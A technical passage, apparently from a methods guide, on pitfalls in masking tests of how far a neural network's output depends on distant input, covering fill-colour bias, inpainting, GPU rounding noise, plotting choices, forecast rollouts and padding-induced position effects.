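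For a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a list, they deleted the selected patches from the list. The transformer kept its original answer far more often. The main comparison changed both the network and the way of removing content, so the difference can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

The bias also affected which regions seemed to matter. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a method that estimates importance from many masked copies of an image, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, LIME's top-ranked regions agreed between colours barely more than random choices would.

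Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the removal test on ResNet-50 and scored each fill colour by the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction masked, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy throughout. When patches were removed in random order, black scored 0.181 and a grey equal to the average colour scored 0.240. Removing the most important patches first did less damage, with scores of 0.340 for black and 0.374 for grey. If the loss of content were the main cause, it should have done more. They attribute the difference to the shape of the masked area, because important patches tend to lie together, while scattered squares look like a maze. One connected patch is therefore a better choice for testing than many scattered ones.

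They also tested whether the classifier could identify a hidden object from the outline of its mask. They covered an object with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the same mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners, which kept the masked area the same. For sunglasses and obelisks, the classifier lost much less accuracy than it should have when the mask had the object's outline, because it could still recognise the object from that outline. The fill colour also caused errors, and under a black mask the classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

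More recent work has found the same problem in medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) showed a brain scan to a vision transformer that correctly reported a tumour. When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy". A tester could easily misread that as evidence that the network used distant tissue to recognize the tumour. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives a similar warning about black fills in satellite images.

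These experiments often hid a large share of the image, whereas a difference image usually comes from one small patch. A 16 by 16 patch covers only 0.5% of a 224 by 224 photograph. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias gets much more severe as more of the image is hidden, so it is probably weaker in most masking tests of reach. But any change above the noise floor counts in a reach test, and that change can be far smaller than the one needed to alter a classifier's answer, so even a weak artefact can produce a false reach.

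### Remedies and their costs

Smooth edges remove the sharp boundary. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, used them to find which parts of an image influenced a network that matches pictures to recordings from the visual cortex of mice. They blended each region into its local mean:

x masked = (1 − G) × x + G × m

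Here m is the local mean and G is a bell-shaped weight equal to 1 at the centre of the patch. They used a standard deviation of 4 pixels, so G is 0.61 at 4 pixels from the centre, 0.14 at 8 and 0.01 at 12, where the mask ends. The smooth patch has no definite edge to measure distance from, and its footprint has to include the whole 25-pixel window. If the network's receptive field is 11 wide, the response can span 25 + 11 − 1 = 35 positions, although most of the change to the input lies near the middle.

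A patch from another sample avoids implausible values, but networks differ in how well they ignore foreign patches. Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, inserted patches from other photographs and found that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, lost much more accuracy than Swin, a transformer of similar size and similar accuracy on unaltered images. After they trained ConvNeXt on images with such patches, it matched the original Swin. If two networks' difference images differ with this fill, the cause may therefore be their tolerance for foreign patches rather than how much they use distant input.

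A useful control is to fill the same patch from two other samples in turn and subtract one masked output from the other. Both inputs contain a patch with the same outline, so much of the network's reaction to the mask cancels, and the remaining difference comes mainly from the patch's contents. Mismatched edges can still contribute, but the tester can smooth them. Sarpong and Commey describe a more thorough version, which averages the output over the values the patch could plausibly take given its surroundings. This requires a model of how likely those values are, which may be hard to build for a large physical field.

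For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which tracks the hidden region through successive layers. Before each convolution, it fills the cells just inside the hole with averages of their neighbours to avoid a sudden edge. With random 16 by 16 patches, this raised the score from 0.240 for grey to 0.577 without retraining. However, the tester has to modify every layer, and the hole shrinks with depth. A 3-wide convolution removes one cell from each side, so an 8-wide hole disappears after four such layers. With a transformer, the tester can delete patches from the input list, so no fill is needed. If the network returns one output per patch, the deleted positions have no output, but the distant positions that matter for reach still do. Sridhar and colleagues found cases in tables of medical data where built-in ways of handling missing data made the bias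 worse.

Training on masked images makes masked inputs less unusual for the network. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions became much more stable. This requires a full training run and produces a different network. Because the new network was trained to work with regions missing, it may use distant parts of the input differently from the network the tester wanted to examine. Retraining may also leave some of the old faults. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches still used the outline of the mask to recognize sunglasses.

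Sridhar and colleagues avoid retraining the whole network by adding a small correction to its outputs, fitted so that the prediction from a masked input matches the prediction from the complete one. This works well for their purpose, but it would defeat a test of reach, which measures the difference between those two predictions. The correction is fitted to remove that difference, whether it comes from an artefact or from a real loss of information.

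Inpainting uses a second model to generate content that fits the surroundings. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because plain masks produce images unlike anything in the data. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that inpainting should replace whole patches, because filling in scattered single pixels is unlike the task the model learned.

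The greater danger is that inpainting puts back what the tester removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester masks the snow, the inpainting model paints more snow, and the classifier appears not to use it. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), the inpainting model rebuilt three rose hips from traces left around the edge of the mask. Widening the mask hid those traces, but a wider mask makes the distance less exact, and it can't help when the surroundings alone reveal the content.

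Smooth physical fields are especially easy to inpaint. If the temperature inside a patch can be predicted closely from the temperature around it, good inpainting will reproduce it almost exactly, and D will be close to zero even if the network uses every cell. An inpainted difference image therefore shows the network's response to the part of the patch that can't be predicted from its surroundings.

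Picard and colleagues found that, among the ordinary fills they tested, those that removed more information generally also produced images further from the training data. They reduced this trade-off by generating an image that brings the classifier's last hidden layer close to zero. That image has to be generated separately for each network, and a network with a gridded output would need an adapted version. For most tests it is more practical to use at least two fills with different weaknesses, such as the dataset mean and patches from several other samples, both with smoothed edges. If a response appears at the same distance with both fills, the fill is less likely to be the cause. If it appears with only one, the tester should investigate the fill before concluding anything about reach.

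### Why the mask belongs at the input

Setting the features at one location in a hidden layer to zero doesn't isolate the patch's influence, although it avoids creating a strange-looking image. Each position in a hidden layer already holds a mixture of several inputs, and the patch's influence has begun to spread. In the earlier one-dimensional example with an 8 in the middle of the input, the 8 adds 4 to the middle cell of the first layer's output and 2 to the cell on each side. Setting that middle cell to zero removes only half of the 8's influence, along with some of its neighbours' influence. In a U-Net, a skip connection can also carry the patch's information around the masked layer.

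Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem in image classifiers. They used photographs with a misleading cue, such as a water background behind a bird, and made a matching copy of each without the cue. They ran both through the same network, then took the hidden values at the cue's location from the copy and put them into the run on the original. After each replacement they ran the remaining layers and calculated

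W = (z − z replaced) / (z − z cue-free)

where z is the network's score for its original prediction. W = 1 means that the replacement had the same effect as removing the cue from the image, and W = 0 means that it had no effect.

Replacement worked in the early layers but not in later ones. Across two sets of photographs, a convolutional network and a transformer, the median point at which W fell and stayed low was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. In 80% to 89% of cases, traces of the cue had begun to spread beyond its original location before that happened. A tester who masked only that location in a late layer could therefore find almost no response to a cue that had strongly affected the prediction.

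Wang and Lu recommend intervening in a hidden layer, but they want to correct a classifier's dependence on a cue while keeping the rest of its processing intact. On the bird photographs, their method reached 93.8% accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, compared with 85.7% when they removed the cue from the input. A test of reach has to keep the patch's original content from entering the network by any route, and only a mask at the input ensures that. Layer masking meets this condition because it hides the patch before the first convolution.

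## Running the test and reading the difference image

Once the tester has chosen a patch and a fill, the test takes only a few steps. It starts with several software settings that can change the output as much as the mask does.

1. Put the network in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which disables random units during training, and makes batch normalization use its saved averages. If the network draws random numbers when it runs, as image generators do, set the same random seed before every run.
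2. Fix the numerical precision, the device and the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together).
3. Run the unmasked input twice under these settings and subtract one output from the other. The largest absolute difference is the noise floor.
4. Fill the patch, check that the masked input differs from the original only inside it, and run the network again.
5. Subtract the masked output from the original output at every position and save the signed result. If the network assigns a label to each cell, subtract the scores for each label, because label numbers are arbitrary.
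6. Compare the result with the calculated footprint.
7. Repeat with other patches, fills and inputs, and keep every difference image.
8. Group the output cells by their distance from the patch and average the absolute differences in each group. This gives the distance profile.

The format of the saved outputs matters in step 5. Half-precision numbers (float16) near 288 are 0.25 apart, so a temperature map in kelvin stored in that format can't show a change of 0.01 K. In single precision (float32), numbers near 288 are about 0.00003 apart.

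### Where the noise floor comes from

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

A GPU, the type of processor that runs most neural networks, splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. Its software chooses the split based on the hardware and the shape of the arrays, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. Repeated runs on one device usually agree exactly, but runs on different generations of GPU may not. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the common programming frameworks, have settings that enforce repeatable results, but *EigenAI* (2026) notes that these settings cover only some operations.

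Changing the batch size can also change the order of addition. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied random inputs by random matrices 10,000 times, running each input once alone and once in a batch of 16. The typical difference was 0.0005 in float16 and 0.0012 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits. The highest output was always in the same position, so a classifier would have predicted the same class both times, but a difference image would have shown the change.

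Yashwanth also reports that the errors at different outputs were correlated, which could give the noise a visible pattern. The evidence for this is weaker, because the measure adds up absolute covariances over about a million pairs of outputs, and chance alone makes that sum positive. It's still worth plotting the difference between the two unmasked runs as an image, so the tester can recognize any noise pattern when it appears in a masked run.

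The effect of batching can be much larger in a complete network. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image networks in *Reproducible by Seed?*. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced every image exactly. For most of the networks, generating an image in a batch of eight instead of alone changed every image, even with the same text and seed. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the average change in bfloat16 was about 0.13 for FLUX 3 Klein and about 9 for SDXL. HiDream-O1's images didn't change in bfloat16, but changed by about 20 in an 8-bit floating-point format. For Janus-Pro-7B, moving to a different GPU changed the images about as much as batching did.

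These generators build an image over many steps, so rounding differences have time to grow. A network that runs once will usually have a lower noise floor. But if the tester runs the original input alone and the masked copies in batches of eight, every difference image will still include the effect of batching. Repeating the original run won't reveal this, because the two results will match exactly and the noise floor will appear to be zero.

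The tester can avoid the problem by including the unmasked input in the same batch as the masked copies. To measure the noise floor, the tester fills a batch with copies of the unmasked input and compares the outputs. This also shows whether an input's place in the batch matters. Conde and colleagues found differences in 197 of 3,150 pairs of batched images with the same text in one SDXL run, but in none of 7,675 pairs in another.

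The noise floor should be the largest difference in these control runs, because many cells would exceed a typical difference by chance. If 1% of cells do so, a 64 by 64 output will contain about 41 false responses, most of them far from a small patch. Even when the control runs match exactly, the tester should ignore differences close to the rounding error, about 10⁻⁷ of the output's size in single precision. Some libraries calculate convolutions with Fourier transforms, which can spread rounding errors from the patch to cells outside its footprint.

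### How the display can mislead

The same difference image can look local or global depending on how the tester plots it.

A signed picture should use a neutral colour at zero and equal limits on either side. With limits of −0.1 and +0.4, the neutral colour falls at +0.15, so regions with no change look negative. An absolute picture avoids this problem but doesn't show whether values rose or fell. Suppose masking makes a network place a narrow band of warm air two cells further east. The signed picture shows the movement as a positive stripe next to a negative one, while the absolute picture shows one broad stripe, as if the whole area had warmed or cooled together.

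Weak distant responses can disappear on a linear colour scale. If 256 shades cover the range from 0 to 0.40, each shade covers about 0.0016, and a response of 0.002 looks almost the same as zero. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same share of the colours, which makes both the response and the noise visible. On a scale from 10⁻⁷ to 1, a difference of 10⁻⁵ is two-sevenths of the way up. The tester should start the logarithmic scale at the noise floor and show everything below it in a single colour.

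Plotting software often scales each image's colours to that image's own peak. A patch with a peak response of 0.001 then looks as influential as one with a peak of 0.4, and the difference between two unmasked runs can look like a strong response across the whole grid. One very strong cell also makes the rest of its image look blank. Images being compared, including the control, need the same colour limits.

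If the output has several variables, any difference image that combines them depends on their units. Masking might change the temperature by 0.5 kelvin and the pressure by 50 pascals. If the two numbers are added, pressure makes up 99% of the total, but only half if it is measured in hectopascals. Dividing each variable's difference by that variable's standard deviation removes the dependence on units. For a forecast, the standard deviation of the variable's change over one time step is often more useful than that of the variable itself. Temperature varies so much between the poles and the tropics that dividing by its overall standard deviation can make an important local difference look negligible.

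Averaging over inputs can also hide a response. If masking raises an output by 0.3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average of D is zero. The average absolute difference is 0.3, the size of the response on each input. But noise doesn't cancel in an average of absolute values either. For normally distributed noise, the average stays at about 0.8 standard deviations however many inputs the tester adds, so the control runs need the same averaging.

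### Distance profiles and measures of reach

Suppose a tester masks a small patch near the middle of a large grid and gets the following invented profile, with distance measured from the patch's centre. A ring between radii a and b has area π × (b² − a²). The table omits the factor π, which is the same for every ring.

| Distance in cells | Mean absolute difference | Area ÷ π | Mean × area ÷ π | Share of total |
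|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.40 | 25 | 10.0 | 47% |
| 5–10 | 0.08 | 75 | 6.0 | 28% |
| 10–20 | 0.01 | 300 | 3.0 | 14% |
| 20–40 | 0.002 | 1,200 | 2.4 | 11% |

The mean difference in the outer ring is only 0.5% of that in the inner ring, but the outer ring contributes 11% of the total difference because it has 48 times the area. The means make the response look local, even though a quarter of the total difference lies more than 10 cells away.

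A single figure for reach therefore means little unless the tester says how it was calculated. The same profile gives several answers:

| Measure of reach | Result |
|---|---|
| Farthest ring above a noise floor of 0.001 | 40 cells |
| Farthest ring above 1% of the innermost mean | 20 cells |
| Radius that contains 90% of the total difference | 23 cells |
| Radius that contains half of the total difference | 6 cells |
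| Radius that contains 90% of the total squared difference | 6 cells |

The last three results assume that the difference is the same throughout each ring. Squaring gives large values much more weight and reduces the outer ring's share from 11% to 0.1%. This matters when comparing published figures, because some researchers use squares. For example, *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (Mohseni, Duffield and Wong, 2026) measures the effective receptive field by the average squared gradient.

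Comparing the difference with the noise floor is the right way to test whether the network responds to distant input at all, but the result depends on the equipment. In the example, a noise floor of 0.005 would reduce the measured reach from 40 cells to 20 without any change in the network. The radius that contains 90% of the total better describes where most of the influence goes, but the total includes noise, which adds up over large outer rings. Noise with a mean absolute value of 0.0005 would account for 0.6 of the outer ring's total of 2.4.

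Averaging over a ring can hide a strong response in one place. The outer ring contains about 3,770 cells, so a difference of 0.5 in one of them raises the mean by only 0.00013. Plotting the largest difference in each ring alongside the mean reveals such a response. A ring also combines all directions. If a network predicts smoke in an east or west wind, separate profiles for the upwind and downwind halves will be more informative than a combined profile.

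If the patch is near an edge, part of each outer ring lies outside the grid, so the tester should count the cells that remain instead of using the formula. On a latitude-longitude grid, cells get narrower towards the poles, so the tester should measure distances in kilometres and weight each cell by its area.

### Common patterns and how to check their causes

The profile leaves out the shape of the response, which often indicates its cause. Local processing produces a compact blob around the patch. The blob should stay inside the footprint and move with the patch when the tester shifts the patch by a multiple of the total stride. If the blob has exactly the patch's outline, the fill may have carried over into a forecast. In that case, subtracting the predicted changes instead, as described earlier, will remove the outline.

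In a U-Net, a halo that fades slowly with distance often comes from the coarse levels, where one layer covers many input cells. To check this, the tester records the values at the coarsest level during the unmasked run and inserts them into the masked run. If the halo disappears, it travelled through that level. A sharp edge around the fill can also cause a halo, but that halo should shrink if the tester smooths the edge.

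Luo and colleagues found that influence in a stack of convolutions tends to have a bell-shaped distribution, so its profile on a logarithmic scale gets steeper with distance. A profile that levels off instead suggests that some of the influence takes a global route.

A nearly uniform offset across the grid usually comes from normalization, and holding the statistics fixed should remove it. Noise can look similar in an absolute picture because its average size is often the same everywhere. The signed picture distinguishes them because an offset keeps the same sign over large areas and noise usually doesn't. Tian warns that a change that looks routine can invalidate a receptive-field argument, so the tester should repeat this check whenever someone replaces a normalization layer.

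A lattice of regularly spaced dots or squares usually comes from strides, pooling or the blocks a transformer divides its input into. The spacing should match the product of some of the strides, such as 2, 4, 8 or 16 cells. If the tester moves the patch by one cell, the lattice should stay in place while the response around the patch moves. Shrinking the image to fit a screen can create a false lattice, so each cell should cover at least one screen pixel.

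If the response drops suddenly to the noise floor along a straight line, that line may be the edge of the footprint, the boundary of a tile (if the software processes the grid in pieces), or the boundary of an attention window (a block to which some transformers restrict each attention layer). Moving the patch by a few cells helps to identify the cause. The edge of a footprint moves with the patch, in steps if the network has strides, while tile and window boundaries stay fixed to the grid. Processing the whole grid at once removes a tile boundary but not a window boundary.

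Padding is the usual cause of a band along the border. The tester can check this by placing the same field inside a larger one, so the old border lies in the interior. If the band moves to the new border, padding caused it.

An isolated spot far from the patch needs the most care to interpret, because it could be an important distant dependence or an accident. Once the control runs have ruled out noise, the tester should check whether the spot is close to the patch by another route, such as across opposite edges joined by circular padding. The tester should then check the original output at the spot. If two labels have almost equal scores there, a tiny change can switch the predicted label, so the difference reflects the near-tie more than the patch's influence.

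If the network has attention, the tester can insert the attention layers' outputs from the unmasked run into the masked run. If the spot disappears, it depended on attention. A real dependence should also remain when the tester changes the fill, and appear on other inputs with similar content in the two places.

### Showing every patch position at once

On a one-dimensional grid, such as a sound recording, the tester can show the response to every patch position in one picture. Each row is a patch position and each column is an output position, as in the table of D(p, q) values described earlier. For an 8-wide patch on 64 cells, the picture has 57 rows and 64 columns and takes 58 runs.

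In the matrix, local influence forms a diagonal band whose width shows how far that influence reaches. A distant dependence appears as a separate area off the diagonal. If the response lies on only one side of the diagonal, influence travels in only one direction. A horizontal stripe marks a patch position that affects every output, and a vertical stripe marks an output that reacts wherever the patch is. In a single difference image, such an output would look like an isolated distant spot, so the matrix helps to distinguish an output that is sensitive to every patch position from one that depends on a particular distant place.

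Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, Sondak and Protopapas (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Models and Interpretability for the Anisotropic Reynolds Stress Tensor*, used such matrices to study a network that models turbulent flow between two walls. The network takes a profile of how quickly the average velocity changes with distance from the wall, and outputs a profile of one part of the Reynolds stress, which describes how turbulence carries momentum. They slid a window of 50 zeros along the input and recorded the effect on every output entry.

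The matrix showed that masking the input near the wall affected the last few entries of the output. The researchers concluded that the network had learned relationships between different positions in the channel. They also made a matrix for the same network before training, when its weights were random, and it looked clearly different. This control shows that the pattern wasn't just a product of the masking technique. Anyone with access to the training code can easily repeat this control.

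The network's layers limit how far these relationships can extend. Its five convolutions have kernels 3, 11, 31, 41 and 41 wide, which gives a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 10 + 30 + 40 + 40 = 123 entries. A 50-entry window can therefore change at most 50 + 122 = 172 output entries, from 61 before the window to 61 after it. The flow profile in this example had 256 points, so part of each row should be blank. A response there would suggest that the code has an error or that batch normalization was running in training mode.

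The matrix doesn't show D itself. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues plotted the absolute change in the prediction error at each output entry:

|L(true value, original output) − L(true value, masked output)|

Here L is the squared error. As in the earlier temperature example, masking can move an output from below the true value to equally far above it, which leaves the error unchanged. A blank area in this kind of matrix therefore doesn't prove that the output stayed the same.

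The size of the window also limits what the matrices can show. In another example, where one wall moves past the other, the profile had only 64 points. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues found that masking the first entries of the input especially affected the last few outputs. But a 50-entry window covers the first 78% of that profile, so the response could have come from input much closer to those outputs. They recommend adjusting the window to the number of points. A window of 5 or 10 entries would have given a much clearer answer here.

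### Forecasts that the network feeds back to itself

Many forecasting networks predict one time step and then use their own output as the next input. Repeating this produces a long forecast, called a rollout. The patch's influence can spread further with each step, so a difference image from the end of a rollout can be nonzero across the whole grid even if the network is strictly local.

In a network with stride 1 and a receptive field 11 cells wide, influence can travel 5 cells in each direction per step. After 13 steps it can travel 65 cells, enough to cross the 64-cell metal plate from the earlier example, so only a test of the first step can show whether the network connects distant places directly.

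The difference can also grow during a rollout. If it doubles at each step, a difference of one millionth reaches about 1 after 20 steps. A long rollout can therefore make rounding errors, or a trivial response to the fill, look like a strong distant effect.

How such differences change over a forecast depends greatly on the network. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, added random noise to the starting fields of several weather networks and compared the resulting forecasts with undisturbed ones. The noise added to each weather variable had the same standard deviation as that variable. In Aurora, Pangu-Weather and SFNO, the difference between the two forecasts eventually levelled off. In GraphCast, it began to grow exponentially early in the rollout.

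Over the first ten days, the difference shrank and then grew. The networks initially removed some of the noise, but the two forecasts later diverged. The size of a difference after several days therefore depends heavily on when the tester measures it. Lehmann and colleagues disturbed the whole globe, so their experiment measures growth over time and doesn't show how far a single patch's influence reaches.

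Their results also support leaving fixed channels unmasked. Aurora produced realistic forecasts even when they replaced its starting weather with a picture of a cat, but the forecasts broke down when they disturbed only the fixed maps of land, soil and elevation. Forecasting software normally supplies these maps again at every step, so a mask on one of them is applied at every step, while a mask on the starting weather is applied only once.

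Physics-based weather models have a similar problem. *Seeding Chaos* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) found that any change to a simulation in one such model, the Weather Research and Forecasting Model, sent tiny errors through the whole model at many times the speed of sound. The likely cause was how the model calculates gradients, which combines many grid points at each time step. The temperature errors began at around a millionth of a degree, but within a day they could grow into differences as large as a region of heavy rain. A researcher could easily mistake these for a real effect of the original change.

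An earlier poster by Ancell, *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, gives figures for a simulation with altered soil moisture. After 20 minutes, the temperature had changed by 0.288 K at the source and by 0.00005 K at a distance of 500 km. After 40 minutes, it had changed by 0.00001 K at 2,000 km. The noise had travelled at about 3,800 km per hour, roughly three times the speed of sound. Differences in rainfall appeared after two to three hours.

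The noise probably has little effect in dry regions but can grow quickly in storms, according to a related talk by Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018), *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments Designed to Study Inadvertent Weather Modification*. A tester who masks the same patch in calm and stormy weather might therefore see differences extend much farther from it in the storm, even if the network's direct response to the patch is the same in both.

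A second, much smaller disturbance can show how much of a difference comes from this kind of growth. The tester leaves the original patch in place, changes one of its values by about a millionth of that variable's standard deviation, and runs the same rollout. Suppose that after 20 steps the full mask shifts a distant output by 0.9 and the tiny change shifts it by 0.8. Almost any disturbance could then have produced most of the difference, so the tester learns little from it about the patch's contents. If the tiny change shifts the output by only 0.0001, growth of small errors can't explain the response to the mask.

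The tester should make this comparison after each step, including the first. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* reports that small disturbances jumped in size within the first step in the 24-hour and 6-hour versions of Pangu-Weather. Even a single-step difference image can therefore contain a trivial disturbance that the model has amplified, particularly when one step covers many hours of weather.

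## Separating border and padding effects from real reach

The difference image for a patch usually changes when the patch is moved from the middle of the grid to near the edge. Much of that change comes from padding.

Subtraction removes part of this effect. In a linear network that pads with zeros or any other fixed value, the padding contributes the same amount to both outputs, so it cancels in D. It doesn't cancel if the padding copies values from the grid, because masking a cell near the edge then changes the copy too.

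Even with fixed padding, the edge cuts off part of the response. In the earlier example with two layers of the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), replacing an 8 with 0 gave the differences 0.5, 2, 3, 2, 0.5. If the 8 is in the first cell of a zero-padded grid, the differences are 2.5, 2, 0.5. The two cells to its left no longer exist, and the first cell loses the 0.5 that would have passed through one of them. With replicate padding, which repeats the edge cell, the differences are 5, 2.5, 0.5. Switching from zero to replicate padding therefore doubles the difference in the first cell, although the weights and the patch are the same.

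Nonlinear units add another effect that doesn't cancel, because padding can block a change at the edge even when both runs use the same padding. Suppose a unit adds three neighbouring cells, subtracts 50 and sets negative results to zero. In a uniform field of 20, it outputs 10. At a zero-padded edge, one of its three cells is padding, so the sum is 40 and the output is 0. If masking lowers one of the field cells by 5, the output in the interior falls from 10 to 5, but the output at the edge stays at 0.

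### How much of the grid reads padding

Each 3-wide layer with stride 1 carries the influence of padding one cell further inward. On a 64 × 64 grid, five such layers leave the central 54 × 54 cells (71% of the grid) unaffected by padding, and twenty leave only the central 24 × 24 (14%). With 32 layers, padding affects every cell. If all strides are 1 and all kernel widths are odd, padding affects the outer (r − 1)/2 cells on each side, where r is the width of the receptive field.

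To keep the whole response clear of padding, the patch has to be further in than this margin. With r = 11, the patch can affect outputs up to 5 cells away, and those outputs must be at least 5 cells from the edge, so the patch needs at least r − 1 = 10 cells between it and the edge. With twenty layers, r = 41, so an 8-cell-wide patch needs 40 cells on each side and a grid at least 88 cells wide. On the 64-cell metal plate, that network's footprint will always include some outputs exposed to padding.

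This calculation covers only local layers. Normalization or attention can carry the effects of padding to every cell.

A constant input shows how strong the border effect is in a trained network. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) ran a traffic-light detector on an image of zeros. The first layer's average output was uniform because the padding matched the image. The second layer's output differed along a one-cell border, which thickened in later layers into lines that spread inward. A tester can do the same with any zero-padded network and measure how far from the edge the output still differs from its value at the center. If the output is uniform, border effects may still appear on real data, because a constant input activates only some of the units that real data would.

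### How zero padding reveals position

Convolutional networks can encode where in an image a feature is, although many researchers had assumed they couldn't because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) showed this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They froze two trained classifiers and trained a small convolution to turn the classifiers' internal features into a map that got steadily brighter from left to right. The target map was the same for every image, so the content of the photographs didn't help. The rank correlation between the predicted and target maps was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the small convolution worked directly from the pixels. ResNet-152 reached 0.99 on completely black images, so the position information had to come from the network.

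In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues traced much of it to padding. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. They also trained small networks with different padding rules and found correlations of 0.41 for zero padding, 0.30 for circular, 0.22 for replicate, 0.21 for reflect and 0.20 for none.

The order of those padding rules is uncertain. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, found that results varied more between repeated trainings of the small convolution than between padding rules. They confirmed the underlying effect by another method, cutting a window out of a larger image and comparing its features when surrounded by padding with its features when surrounded by the rest of the image. When they averaged the differences over many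 images, every padding rule they tried left a consistent pattern, even one that drew random values. The pattern grew stronger during training.

Position information can extend far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed a 56-pixel photograph in the top left or bottom right of a black canvas and trained networks to identify which corner it was in. They then added increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18 could still do the task with a border of 128 pixels. In an ordinary 224-pixel image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so position information could be available everywhere. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is 33 pixels wide, failed far from the edge.

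In their 2021 paper, Islam and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with distance from the border. They divided a canvas into squares, pasted a 32-pixel photograph into one of them and trained ResNet-18 to classify it, with and without zero padding. They tested every square and averaged the results for squares at the same distance from the nearest edge. Removing padding reduced accuracy most in the outermost squares. The loss was smaller towards the centre but didn't disappear.

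On a white canvas of 13 by 13 squares, average accuracy was 79.7% with padding and 24.9% without. On a black canvas, it was 81.7% with padding and 78.8% without, so the zeros in the canvas largely substituted for padding. Some of the gap on the white canvas may exist because the networks without padding had to stretch their shrunken grids back to size, which moves features slightly out of line near the edges.

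These effects can cause serious errors. The detector that Alsallakh and colleagues studied gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when it fell within a certain horizontal band. The score was high when they shifted the scene up or down. They also found that border effects can differ from side to side, so a tester should check all four edges. In many classifiers, a layer with stride 2 uses the padding on the left and top of a 224-pixel image but not on the right and bottom. A 225-pixel image avoids this asymmetry.

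*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) later estimated that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialize in detecting padding. But a network that can work out positions may not use them everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, compared trained image generators with formulas for the best output a network could produce with different amounts of position information. U-Nets trained on digits, clothing or small photographs of objects best matched a formula in which only cells near the border have information about their location. A U-Net trained on faces better matched a formula that gives every cell its location, possibly because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every picture.

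Position information can make the response depend on where the patch is, although it creates no difference by itself because both runs contain it. A network trained on faces might respond across the whole image when the tester masks a mouth in its usual place, but barely respond when the tester masks the same mouth near the top of the image. Testing a single patch position therefore can't establish the network's typical reach.

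### Position information in transformers

Attention alone ignores order and position, so most transformers receive position information separately. Some are designed to get it from padding. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021) uses a zero-padded convolution for this, and removing the padding lowered a small model's accuracy from 72.4% to 70.5%. *PVT v2* (2021) uses a similar design. Testers should therefore look for border effects in transformers too.

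Other transformers use relative encodings, which supply only the distance between two positions, but a network may still work out absolute positions from them. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear models to predict coordinates from the features of several image transformers. They used microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, so the images themselves offered few clues to position. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.97 for DINOv3, which uses relative encoding, and 0.86 for DINOv2, which learns a separate encoding for each position. It was only 0.07 for an ordinary supervised classifier that also learned a separate encoding for each position. A tester therefore can't infer from the type of encoding how much position information remains in the output.

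Pawlowsky and colleagues then replaced DINOv2's encoding with a penalty on attention that grows with distance, measured as if opposite edges of the image were joined. After further training, R² fell to −0.06, so the linear model could no longer predict position. Pixel-labelling accuracy stayed about the same.

Position information can also fade within a network. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), a simple classifier could identify a patch's exact position with 100% accuracy from the early layers of a supervised transformer, but with only 8.1% accuracy from the input to the last block. Zeroing 20 position-related features at an early block immediately cut accuracy from 100% to 21.5%, while zeroing 20 random features had no effect there. A tester could remove such features from both the unmasked and masked runs to see whether a distant response depends on them. Removing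 them changes the network, so the tester should also check that its unmasked output is still reasonable.

For sequences, the tester has to give the original and masked versions the same amount of padding. Software often pads texts to equal length to process them together. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that changing the amount of padding on the left changed an average of 20.1% of the labels predicted by models with learned absolute positions. Models that used only relative distances gave the same label in all 29,463 comparisons. If the amount of padding differs between the two versions, the difference in output may therefore come entirely from the padding.

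### When a masked patch looks like a border

A patch of zeros gives the first layer the same values as zero padding. If a network uses those values to locate the edge, it may respond as if the grid had an edge at the patch. Outputs that depend on position could then change far from the patch, whatever the patch originally contained.

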